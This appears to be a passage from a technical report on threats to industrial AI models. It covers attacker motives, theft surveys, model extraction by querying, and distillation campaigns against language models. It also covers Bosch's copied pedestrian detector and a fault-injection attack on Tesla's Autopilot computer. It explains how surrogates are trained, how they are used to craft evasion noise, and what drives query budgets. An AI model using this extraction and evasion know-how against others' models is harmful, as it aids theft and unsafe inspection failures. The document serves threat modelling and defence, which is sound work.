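|---|---|---|---|
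| Competitors and clone makers | Saved development cost, cheap clones, process know-how | Bought products, customer accounts, recruited staff | Lawsuits, and the work of fitting the model to other hardware |
| Insiders | Money, a better job, revenge | Training data, code, weights, signing keys | Logs and colleagues can identify them |
| State services | Know-how for companies at home, preparation for sabotage | Networks, suppliers, recruited insiders | Time and staff for each target |
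| Criminals | Ransom, sale of stolen data | Company networks, often through phishing | They need a victim or buyer who will pay |
| Customers who tamper | Avoided fees, unlocked functions, looser limits | The device itself, for as long as they like | Loss of warranty and updates, liability after an accident |
| Researchers | Publications, reputation, rewards | Bought or borrowed products | Law, professional rules and small budgets |

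A competitor with its own engineers wants to use an industrial camera to save time or learn process know-how, such as which flaws count as defects. A clone maker wants to sell cheap copies of the camera and its model together, and doesn't need to understand either. Tying the model to a protected chip would obstruct the clone maker, but a competitor could still learn from the camera's outputs.

In *Industrial Security und Produktpiraterie 2024* (2024), a survey by the German machinery makers' association VDMA, 58 per cent of the companies that answered said direct competitors were behind the copies of their products. Professional large-scale copyists were named by 42 per cent and state-owned companies by 18 per cent. Only 6 per cent named customers, down from 26 per cent in 2022, and none named suppliers. But just 33 companies answered, so 6 per cent is only two companies. Most of the copies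 were of components and outward design, which anyone who buys a machine can study. Customers may play a larger part in the theft of software, as they did in the AMSC and Versata cases.

Employees and contractors can reach assets that no outsider sees. Money and a better job are familiar motives, but AI adds another, because people who label training data may be teaching a machine to do their own work. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner who said that a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling. A foundry's inspectors would be in a similar position if a camera maker asked them to label castings. They could do damage without any technical skill by labelling cracked castings as good.

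State intelligence services can spend more on stealing a model than it would ever earn. Courts can seldom punish intelligence officers, so the expected penalty is close to zero. An ordinary camera maker is protected because these services have many possible targets and need a reason to choose it. Supplying arms factories or power stations would be such a reason.

Criminals rarely have a use for a casting-inspection model, but its owner may pay to keep it secret. *The state of ransomware in manufacturing and production 2025* (2025), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that extortion without encryption rose from 3 to 10 per cent of attacks on manufacturers in a year, while attacks in which data was encrypted fell from 74 to 40 per cent. Sophos considers the high value of manufacturers' intellectual property one likely reason for the rise. Backups let a company recover encrypted data,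 but they can't keep stolen weights secret.

Customers who tamper usually want to save modest sums. A driver might unlock a paid driver-assistance function, or a machine owner might send false readings to a maintenance service to get a part replaced under warranty. A foundry with an urgent delivery might loosen the camera's threshold so that doubtful castings pass. The losses add up when one person finds a method and sells it to others. If 20,000 drivers each avoided a fee of 500 euros, the maker would lose up to 10 million euros, depending on how many would otherwise have paid. Users of online services already cooperate in this way. One practitioner told Grosse and colleagues about watching users try different comments to see which ones a spam filter caught, and then share what they learned.

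Researchers gain little money from an attack, and they usually tell the maker before they publish. But once they have published a method in full, other attackers can repeat it without the months of work that went into it, so *C* falls for all of them. The maker can also benefit from the research if it hears of the fault early and can still update the devices in service.

Any of these attackers may also steal a model to prepare a different attack. A casting supplier who wants to get faulty parts past an inspection camera could try out disguises on a stolen copy of the model until one works. The supplier would then need only one attempt on the production line, where repeated failures would attract attention.

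### How often attackers succeed in German industry

*Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), a survey by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, found that 67 per cent of the companies surveyed had suffered theft, industrial espionage or sabotage in the previous twelve months, and another 29 per cent suspected that they had. Bitkom's research arm telephoned managers at 1,003 companies between April and June 2026. Every company had at least ten employees and a million euros in yearly revenue.

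Bitkom puts the year's losses at 211 to 270.8 billion euros. The lower figure covers only companies that were sure of an incident. The upper figure assumes that a further 10 per cent of companies suffered one, the average share of suspected cases from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 survey produced a single figure of 289.2 billion. Losses from attacks on models could fall under several of the types of loss counted.

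| Type of loss | 2025, billion euros | 2026, billion euros | How an attack on a model could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to counterfeits | 30.6 | 38.9 | Clones that contain a copied model |
| Failure, theft or damage of systems and operations | 73.3 | 36.5 | A manipulated model that stops a line |
| Damage to reputation | 15.9 | 21.1 | Publicised misjudgements |
| Sales lost with a competitive advantage | 23.1 | 18.2 | A rival that catches up sooner |
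| Extortion with stolen data | 15.6 | 5.0 | A threat to publish the weights |
| Patent infringement | 16.0 | 0.9 | Little, because secrecy protects most models |

Counterfeits and lost competitive advantage, the two types most relevant to model theft, make up 27 per cent of the lower total. These figures are rough. Reported losses from patent infringement fell by 94 per cent in one year, which is more likely to reflect how managers estimate, or which companies answered, than a real fall in infringement.

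Among the 671 companies that were sure of an incident, 62 per cent traced at least one to organised crime and 37 per cent to a foreign intelligence service. The share for intelligence services was up from 28 per cent in 2025 and 7 per cent in 2023. Part of this rise may come from better information, since half of the companies that knew something about their attackers had learned it from the authorities, compared with 24 per cent in 2024. Twenty-three per cent of companies reported unintentional harm by current or former employees, and 19 per cent reported deliberate harm.

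Only 9 per cent of companies in Bitkom's survey blamed a competitor, against 58 per cent in VDMA's survey of machinery makers. Much of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions. Bitkom asked who carried out thefts, espionage and sabotage, which companies mostly infer from log files, while VDMA asked who made or commissioned copies, which companies can see at a trade fair. A gang or an intelligence service could steal a model that a competitor later sells, so the threat model should record who might take an asset separately from who might profit from it.

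Product piracy affected 46 per cent of the machinery makers in 2024, down from 72 per cent two years earlier, but VDMA warns that the survey's new questions about cybersecurity may have attracted companies that had no trouble with piracy. It estimates the sector's yearly loss to piracy at 4.1 billion euros. Companies that lost money to piracy lost an average of 3.5 per cent of their revenue, including damage to reputation and false warranty claims. For the inspection company, with sales of 40 million euros, that would be 1.4 million a year from piracy of every kind.

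Copied digital services are the category closest to a copied model. In 2024, 11 per cent of the companies that described their copies reported such cases, up from 2 per cent in 2022. The 2024 figure represents about five companies, too few to establish a trend.

Over two years, serious cyber incidents hit 23 per cent of the machinery makers surveyed. The rate was 3 per cent for companies with fewer than 250 employees and between 28 and 41 per cent for larger ones. Fraunhofer AISEC, which compiled the survey, adds in *Protection against cyber attacks is becoming increasingly important* that companies' need for secrecy makes the damage hard to estimate.

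A later survey by the same two organisations used a broader measure. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Current VDMA Study Shows Progress on Cyber-Resilience*, 55 per cent of companies reported some harm from security incidents, fewer than in 2019. All About Industries' *Cyber Resilience of Companies is Increasing* reports that 29 per cent had production outages and 32 per cent lost money as a result. None reported an incident in the previous two years that endangered people or the environment.

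None of these surveys counts attacks on AI models separately, so at most they give a rough upper limit on the probability of theft. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 30 per cent of companies were sure that someone had digitally stolen business data from them within the year. Most stolen data is unrelated to models. Euro Security's *Economic Security 2025* reports that 69 per cent of affected companies had lost communications data and 57 per cent customer data, while almost one in three had lost intellectual property such as patents or research data. Trained weights would be a small part of that intellectual property, so a manufacturer that used 30 per cent as the yearly probability of losing its model would almost certainly overestimate the risk.

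### What practitioners feared, and what they had seen

Surveys of people who build AI provide more direct evidence, though it is older and mostly from outside manufacturing. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on a model would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose evasion. None chose evasion through physical objects such as altered road signs. The interviewers noted that the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones, so a maker of driver-assistance cameras might well have answered differently.

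Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. Most still considered ordinary security more urgent. One analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

Two years later, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17 per cent said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

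None of the five was a theft, but this is weak evidence that thefts were rare, because copying a model leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Six other respondents described data breaches and nine gave answers too vague to classify, so these incidents could include a stolen model. The sample also leaned towards healthcare and IT security.

When the researchers described model theft to them, some practitioners considered it relevant. They expected to lose intellectual property, or feared that a competitor could match their results with little effort. Others gave reasons not to worry, and these reasons apply unevenly to industrial products:

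- **Nobody outside can query the model.** This may hold for a model that a factory uses only on its own machines. It fails for any camera or service that the maker sells.
- **Outsiders lack the domain knowledge to use it.** This deters strangers, but a competitor in the same trade has much of that knowledge already and can hire the rest, as Sinovel did.
- **New versions soon replace the model.** This is a good reason where production changes quickly. It is weaker for a model that stays in a car for fifteen years.
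- **The copy would be worth little to anyone else.** This is plausible for a model fitted to one plant, but not for one that a maker sells to a whole industry.
- **The model runs on customers' devices, so attackers will know it anyway.** This describes a risk that the company has accepted, and a maker whose income depends on the model should want to know how large that risk is.

### Copying on an industrial scale

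Large-scale model theft already happens. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about Chinese developers that copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a standard technique when the owner of the original model agrees to it, and is called model extraction otherwise.

The agencies allege that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from at least late 2024. The companies allegedly collected billions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

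The companies allegedly wanted particular abilities more than general knowledge. NSA, CISA and FBI list step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, legal work, customer-service dialogue and carrying out tasks independently. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. To get around regional restrictions, the companies used cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which lowered the cost.

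The advisory's summary mentions significantly shorter development times and lower spending from the copying but gives no figures. The agencies call the best-known figure, DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo had made a similar point in April 2026, warning that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

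These are accusations by one government against another country's companies, and some details conflict. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and both models came out later in 2025. But Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation.

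### Does this apply to a casting camera?

The campaigns suggest that competitors will break a supplier's terms of use when copying saves them enough and foreign courts are unlikely to reach them. This applies to a maker of industrial cameras as much as to OpenAI, but copying the camera maker's model would not necessarily save a competitor as much.

A language model's answers cover almost any subject, so they can help train a general-purpose product for millions of users. A casting-inspection model does one task, and its outputs are useful only to the few companies that sell similar equipment. Fewer attackers therefore have a reason to copy it, although each of them may want it badly.

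The inputs are also harder to obtain. A computer can generate millions of written questions at little cost, but a competitor that wants to see how a camera classifies a rare defect needs a casting with that defect, or a realistic image of one. By querying the camera, the competitor would get labels almost free, but it would still have to collect the rare castings, pay for validation and do much of the engineering. Stealing the weights could spare it most of the data costs as well. Direct theft therefore has a greater advantage over querying for a narrow industrial model than for a language model whose developer keeps the weights in a guarded data centre.

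A copied language model can sell well even if it only appears to match the original, because users tolerate some wrong answers. A foundry that supplies brake parts can tolerate fewer. A copied model that agrees with the original on ordinary castings but misses rare cracks could lead to a recall, and its seller would have to answer for it. That risk reduces what a competitor that wants a lasting business gains from copying, but it hardly matters to a clone maker that expects to disappear before the first complaint.

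The chance of detection depends on how the maker sells the model. A company that sells a maintenance service to forty customers knows which machine should be sending each reading, so a competitor would need to pose as a customer or persuade a real one to help, much as the Chinese companies allegedly used intermediaries. Readings that no real bearing could produce would also stand out. If the maker instead sells an inspection camera that works offline, the buyer can show it as many castings as they like without the maker seeing the queries.

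## How is a model copied by querying it, and what does the copy cost?

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying the product as a customer would, without needing to break in. An early paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), demonstrated this on commercial services that answer customers' queries over the internet, including Amazon's. The attacks produced exact copies of some simple models.

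Exact copying is possible when a model has few weights. Suppose a maintenance service multiplies each of ten sensor readings by its own weight, adds up the results and a constant, and reports the total as a risk score. The attacker must find eleven unknown numbers, and each query supplies one equation, so eleven suitable queries are enough. Exact copying is impractical for an image model with millions of weights, so the attacker settles for a surrogate, a model with different weights that behaves in much the same way.

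### How extraction works

The attacker submits chosen inputs to the original model, *f*, and records each input *x* with its output *f*(*x*). The attacker then trains a surrogate model, *g*, on these pairs so that *g*(*x*) matches *f*(*x*) as often as possible. This is ordinary training, except that the original model, rather than human inspectors, supplies the labels.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and distinguishes four kinds of input for querying them. For an inspection camera, these would be images from the same production lines as the original training data, images of similar castings from elsewhere, images of unrelated things, and computer-generated images.

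An attacker can use fewer queries by choosing each batch based on the earlier answers. In active learning, a standard technique, the attacker picks the inputs on which the current surrogate is least certain, because those answers improve it most.

The attacker doesn't need to know the original's architecture. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tried 180 attack set-ups on each of three image models. With only 1,000 queries, a smaller network copied two of the models better than a network with the original's architecture did. The larger network did better when trained on 45,000 answers.

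### Accuracy and fidelity

An attacker can judge a surrogate against the truth or against the original. Let *N* be the number of test inputs and *y* the correct answer for input *x*:

accuracy = (number of inputs for which *g*(*x*) = *y*) ÷ *N*

fidelity = (number of inputs for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N*

Suppose an inspection camera judges 100 castings and gets 90 right. Two rivals make copies and test them on the same castings.

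| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts of the original that the copy repeats | 87 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Mistakes of the original that the copy repeats | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fidelity | 96 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Accuracy | 88 per cent | 94 per cent |

There are only two possible verdicts, so a copy that disagrees with the original where the original is wrong must be right. Copy A corrects one mistake, which raises the number of correct verdicts from 87 to 88. Copy B corrects eight and reaches 94. Copy B is therefore more accurate than both copy A and the original, although copy A imitates the original more closely.

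Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity in a copy depends on their goal. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting extraction, distinguishes stealing from reconnaissance. A competitor who wants to sell inspection cameras needs an accurate copy and has no use for the original's mistakes. If a casting supplier wants to rehearse ways of fooling the camera, the copy must reproduce those mistakes, because the supplier is looking for them.

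Copies sometimes outperform originals. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked one model that was 93.6 per cent accurate, and their best copy was 96.7 per cent accurate, with a fidelity of 93.5 per cent. The copy repeated 98 per cent of the original's correct answers but only 21 per cent of its mistakes. It had an advantage because its training started from weights pretrained on a large public photo collection, while the original's did not.

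Correct answers are easier to imitate than mistakes, probably because they follow patterns visible in the images. When the copy and the original had the same architecture, fidelity never exceeded the original's accuracy. A manufacturer that improves its model may therefore also make it easier to copy faithfully.

A copy can have high average fidelity and still be useless. If an inspection model rejects two castings in a hundred, a program that passes every casting has a fidelity of 98 per cent. Anyone assessing a copy needs separate fidelity figures for sound castings and for each type of defect.

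Counting matching answers doesn't work for models that return a number, such as the remaining life of a bearing. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) instead measures fidelity with *R*², which is 1 when the copy's numbers match the original's exactly and falls as they diverge. Its experiments were limited to 500 queries, and more could have given a different result. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the number of queries used.

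### What determines the number of queries

The most important factor is how closely the attacker's data resembles the original model's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues measured this on small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and animals. The table gives the fidelity of copies of the model that was 93.6 per cent accurate. The attacker chose queries at random and saw only labels, without confidence scores.

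| Queries | Same kind of data as the original | Same subjects from another source | Computer-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

A thousand queries with the right kind of image produced a better copy than 45,000 with generated images. Most of the copy's quality also came from the first few thousand queries. With the best data, going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries added 8.5 points, and the next 35,000 added only 2.4.

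Active learning raised the copy's fidelity from 73 to 79 per cent when the attack used 10,000 generated images. Earlier attacks without real images typically used millions of queries, although some produced more accurate copies.

Extraction is harder when the attacker's data doesn't match the model's training data, but it is still possible. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that attackers can still recover meaningful behaviour with such data and restricted query access. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an attack that produced poor copies of a model that was 90 per cent accurate. After 8,000 queries, the copy was 59 per cent accurate when the attacker had the same kind of data as the original, and 31 per cent when the images were unrelated. *MEAOD* (2023), which tested attacks on object detectors, also found that success depended on good query data, while using a different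 architecture from the original made the copy only slightly worse.

An attacker with enough samples from the original model's training distribution, however, has little reason to query it, because, as *D-ADD* (2025) points out, they could train a comparable model by other means. The inspection company therefore has most to fear from a rival that has plenty of castings but few reliable verdicts on them. Such a rival could use the company's camera to label its castings cheaply.

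The second factor is how much detail the model returns. A confidence score helps the attacker because it shows how close a casting was to the threshold. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Atli and colleagues, who sent 100,000 queries to a model that was 94.6 per cent accurate. Their copy was 88.2 per cent accurate when the model returned probabilities and 53.6 per cent accurate when it returned only labels.

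Explanations can reveal even more. Some vision systems mark the part of an image that led to the verdict, which helps a worker find a crack but also shows an attacker what the model's decision depends on. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, warns that query counts can be misleading. A server may have to run the model many times to produce one explanation, so a query that returns an explanation can release far more information than an ordinary query.

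The difficulty of the task also affects how well an attack works. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their review that attacks generally work better on models that read handwritten digits than on those that recognise traffic signs or house numbers. Copying only part of a model takes fewer queries than copying all of it. A rival that already detects surface scratches well might want to copy only the camera's crack detection, and could use all its queries for that.

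*Model Extraction*, a short guide by the US research organisation RAND, rates the consequences of extraction as high and its difficulty as low to moderate if the owner has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits. Extraction is harder for models with complex outputs, such as those that control a machine. A controller's response may depend on everything the machine has done in the last few seconds, so an attacker has to cover many more situations than for a model that takes single photographs as input.

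### How far the research applies to industrial models

Most of this evidence comes from tasks much easier than industrial inspection. According to Oliynyk and colleagues' review, 45 of the 47 papers tested attacks on standard collections of tiny images. None tested attacks on the most advanced image architectures, and the reviewers consider it an open question whether attacks with artificial data would work on high-resolution images. Few papers used images of the same subject from another source, although a competitor in the same trade would probably have such images.

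The papers are also hard to compare because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows about the original model. No more than eleven papers share the same assumptions. *SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers for a similar reason.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GraphIP-Bench* by running twelve attacks under the same conditions on graph neural networks, which process data about linked things, such as atoms in a molecule or products that customers buy together. They conclude that medium budgets are enough to copy these models easily. For one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half the largest budget and then levelled off. Using a different architecture for the copy reduced its fidelity but didn't prevent the theft.

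In the same benchmark, average fidelity at the smallest query budget ranged from 36 to 73 per cent on a dataset of computer products, depending on the attack. Results for some attacks also varied widely between runs. Models were harder to copy when linked items tended to belong to different classes.

No theory yet predicts how many queries it takes to copy a particular model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems. A manufacturer that wants a number has to copy its own model using more and more queries and see where the copy's fidelity levels off.

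### Bosch's two accounts of a copied pedestrian detector

Bosch has published the best-known industrial example of extraction, in a research paper and in sales slides. The paper, *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021), describes attacks on two models of the kind that cars use. Its authors all worked for Bosch's engineering subsidiary in India.

The first model detected pedestrians. The researchers had black-box access and queried it with artificial inputs. They scored the original and the copy by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover. If each outline covers 100 squares and they share 90, the score is 90 ÷ 110, or 82 per cent. The original scored 96.1 per cent and the copy 85.7 per cent, which is 89 per cent of the original's score.

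The researchers then used the copy to attack the original. They calculated image noise that would mislead the copy, added it to images and showed these to the original. This fooled the original without access to its weights, but it took a noise level of 7 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the 5 per cent they needed with direct access. These percentages measure the amount of noise and don't show how often the attack succeeded.

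Such an attack doesn't always carry over from the copy to the original. When Oliynyk and colleagues altered images to fool their copies, at most 16 per cent of these images also fooled the originals. They suspect their alterations were too slight. Bosch's researchers may have succeeded because they used stronger noise.

The second model recognised 43 types of traffic sign with 97 per cent accuracy. With black-box access, the researchers queried it with random square blobs, and the copy reached 91.69 per cent. They then tried a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has some knowledge of the model or its data. They added altered versions of 3 per cent of the original dataset's images to the queries, and the copy reached 94.47 per cent.

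Both copies' scores are "top-5" accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right sign is among the model's five best guesses. Picking five signs at random would score 12 per cent. A car has to act on one answer, so these figures make the copies look more useful than they would be on the road. Even so, querying the traffic-sign model with meaningless blobs yielded a surprising amount of information about it.

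AIShield is Bosch's product for protecting AI models. Its sales slides present the theft of a pedestrian detector for autonomous driving as an "ethical hacking case" (AIShield, 2021), and later slides repeat the claim (AIShield, 2022).

| | Research paper | Sales slides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the copy | 85.7 per cent overlap, against 96.1 for the original | Accuracy within 4 per cent of the original's |
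| Attacker's access | Black-box, with artificial inputs | Not stated |
| Number of queries | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time | Not stated | Under two hours |
| Cost of the original | Not stated | About 2 million euros |
| Cost of the copy | Not stated | A fraction of the original's |

The two accounts may describe the same experiment, but neither establishes that. One copy could have both a 10.4-point gap in overlap and a gap of less than 4 per cent in accuracy. If a test counts a pedestrian as found whenever the outlines overlap by at least half, a copy that draws looser outlines can still find nearly everyone. The slides don't describe how AIShield measured accuracy, so a reader can't check this explanation.

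Two hours is plausible for the querying and training. Amazon's service took about 100 milliseconds per query in the 2016 attacks. At that speed, an attacker could submit 50,000 queries in 83 minutes, leaving 37 minutes to train the copy. The two hours probably exclude the time engineers spent developing the attack.

The 2 million euros is the cost of developing the original. The thief would save that much only if the copy were ready to sell after those two hours.

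In sample reports from the product, the result depends strongly on the number of queries. In one, AIShield made 500 grey-box queries, obtained a copy with 58 per cent of the original's overlap score and rated the risk as low. In another, AIShield copied a forecasting model with 50,000 black-box queries and rated the risk as critical. In a third report, from Bosch, the original was 78 per cent accurate and the copy 75 per cent, a gap similar to the one in the slides.

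Bosch has a commercial interest in these results. Lekkala and colleagues state in a footnote that they are primary members of the team developing AIShield, which Bosch launched as a start-up in May 2022 (Bosch, 2022). AIShield mentions more than 40 customers in its brochure, *Full Stack AI Application Security*. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and independent researchers have made copies of similar quality. But a company that sells protection has a reason to publish its most alarming case, and the slides give too little detail to repeat the experiment. The paper is evidence for a threat model that extraction works on vehicle models, but the slides are not a sound basis for estimating time or cost.

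### How many queries real products allow

Researchers usually assume that attackers can make more queries than most companies allow. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023. About 35 per cent said that third parties could query their model and see its outputs, the access most extraction attacks require. In about 4 per cent of cases, outsiders could also obtain the model itself, so they did not need queries to copy it.

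The researchers compared the budgets that practitioners reported with those in 40 papers on extraction.

| Queries a third party can make | Practitioners | Papers that assume this budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | 0 |

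Twenty-five of the 40 papers assume between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only 12 per cent of practitioners reported. Most of the other practitioners allowed no queries, very few or an unlimited number. The research is still relevant, because a model with unlimited queries would allow enough for any of the 40 attacks. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be feasible against about 24 per cent of the models in the survey, and one that needs more than 100,000 against about 17 per cent.

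These figures probably understate how exposed industrial products are. Grosse and colleagues used "third party" to mean anyone, and counted a company's clients, like its employees, as insiders. A foundry that has bought an inspection camera is a client, so the 35 per cent may not include its access. Only 9 per cent of the practitioners worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and the largest group came from companies with fewer than 50 employees.

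A camera that works offline belongs in the "unlimited" row, whatever its maker intended. A maintenance service is closer to the middle of the table, because each customer has a certain number of machines, each sending readings at a certain rate.

In about 10 per cent of cases in the survey, outsiders could see outputs but couldn't choose the inputs. Researchers have hardly studied this, but it is common in factories. A foundry that checks ten million castings a year receives 10,000 verdicts in under nine hours of continuous production. The foundry only has to save the verdicts with photographs of the castings, and the camera's maker would see nothing unusual.

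Almost all of those 10,000 castings would be sound. If one casting in 10,000 has a particular rare crack, nine hours of production yields one example and a year yields about a thousand. A patient customer can collect the rare cases that an outsider would have to buy or make.

### The full price of a copy

Published costs of copying a model usually cover only the first steps. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2025) reports copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines, for under $300. The copies found relevant documents about as well as the originals. Image queries can be just as cheap, as 50,000 would cost $75 at the $1.50 per 1,000 requests that Google charged for general image analysis.

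Oliynyk and colleagues' review treats query fees as a lower bound, because they leave out training and the search for a suitable architecture and settings. The reviewers call the full cost of a model an open question. For an industrial product, the calculation has to include at least:

price of a copy = access + inputs + queries + engineering + validation + certification + hardware

A rival of the invented inspection company could build its own model for 2.0 million euros, or buy one of the company's cameras and copy the model by querying it. The figures for certification and hardware are also invented.

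| Item | Own model, euros | Copy by querying, euros |
|---|---|---|
| Camera bought for querying | 0 | 50,000 |
| Staff time for queries | 0 | 20,000 |
| Labels | 600,000 | 0 |
| Rare-defect collection | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Engineering | 720,000 | 480,000 |
| Computing | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Validation | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| **Total for the model** | **2,000,000** | **1,230,000** |
| Certification and customer approval | 100,000 | 100,000 |
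| Camera, lighting and housing | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| **Total for the product** | **2,500,000** | **1,730,000** |

Copying the model saves a rival 770,000 euros, or 31 per cent of the cost of bringing a product to market. Most of the saving comes from the labels. Engineering also costs less because the rival knows that the task is feasible and can check its progress against a working product. The queries make up about 1 per cent of the cost of the copied product.

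Validating a copy costs as much as validating an original model, but an attacker that skips this step can badly misjudge the copy. In a study by Oliynyk and colleagues, one surrogate trained on 1,000 generated images had a fidelity of 91 per cent on other generated images, but only 66 per cent on real photographs. A rival that tested its copy only on artificial castings could make the same error. It needs real castings that human inspectors have assessed, because labels from the original model would include its mistakes.

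The rival also has to obtain its own approvals. Authorities approve a driver-assistance function as part of a particular vehicle, and a foundry's customers may demand evidence that a new inspection system finds dangerous faults. A maker that trained its own model can show where the data came from and who labelled it, while a rival that copied the model would have to invent those records or admit the copying.

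Extraction has an advantage over stolen weights only in hardware. Stolen weights are tuned to images from the original's lens and lamp. A surrogate can be trained on the rival's own camera images of the same castings, so it will suit the rival's product from the start, although the rival still has to develop that camera.

Whether the copy is profitable depends on the risk of being caught. In this example, a successful copy saves the rival 840,000 euros in labels and engineering, and the attempt costs 70,000 for the camera and staff time. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of paying 3 million in damages, its expected profit is 420,000 − 70,000 − 300,000 = 50,000 euros. An offline camera sends its maker no record of the queries. If that halves the chance of paying damages, the expected profit rises to 200,000 euros.

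A clone maker would pay less if it skipped validation and certification, and so would a large customer that wants a copy only for its own plants. A foundry that already runs the camera has the hardware and can collect examples of rare defects from its own production, so it could make a copy for about 680,000 euros. It would then have to keep retraining the copy itself.

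## How is a model taken from a device, a network or by an insider?

*TinyMLOps* distinguishes direct theft, in which an attacker obtains a model's weights, from indirect theft, in which the attacker queries the model and trains a surrogate to imitate it. A directly stolen copy has 100 per cent fidelity, so it matches the original on rare cracks as well as on sound castings.

Someone who owns the device can open it, often lawfully, and make thousands of failed attempts to extract the model without the maker noticing. If they destroy one camera, they can buy another. Query limits and per-query charges work in the cloud because the maker's own servers count the queries. *TinyMLOps* points out that counting them securely is much harder on an offline device in the user's hands.

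The device's owner also gains an advantage over time. A camera sold today may still be in use in ten years, and by then anyone who opens it can use methods published since it was sold. The maker can fix the camera's software with an update, but not a flaw in its chip.

The weights on a device may differ from those on the developers' servers because makers often store each weight with fewer digits to fit the model on a small chip. Such models can run well, but according to *TinyMLOps* they are harder to train. A thief could therefore use the copy at once but might struggle to improve it.

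### Opening the device: Tesla's driver-assistance computer

In the best-documented attempt on a vehicle, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They used fault injection, in this case disturbing a chip's power supply so that the chip skipped a security check. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the programme entry for their talk at a German hackers' congress, reports that they gained full control of the computer and could extract its code, user data and several cryptographic keys. One key identifies that computer to Tesla's servers.

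The equipment was cheap. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* reports that the tools cost about 600 euros, and The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reports that the students bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer. They also retrieved location data and reconstructed videos of journeys by the car's former owner. A maker that protects its model poorly may therefore also expose its customers' data.

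The attack mainly required labour. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) says the students needed several months to tune their equipment, then more work to interpret the extracted data because Tesla used its own file formats. Some of the data remained encrypted. Keysight also argues that any professional hardware laboratory could easily repeat the attack with modern test equipment. Keysight sells such equipment and so has an interest in making this claim, but the students did succeed with much simpler tools.

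The team's summary of the 2023 attack does not list weights among the things it recovered. *Glitching AP4*, a later set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, covers the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Largely the same attack worked on that computer, and the team found no new protections against it. A low success rate is hardly an obstacle once an attacker has tuned the equipment. In a test on one chip, only 292 of 60,083 attempts (0.5 per cent) succeeded, but the equipment made 33 attempts a second, so the whole test took half an hour and produced a success about every six seconds.

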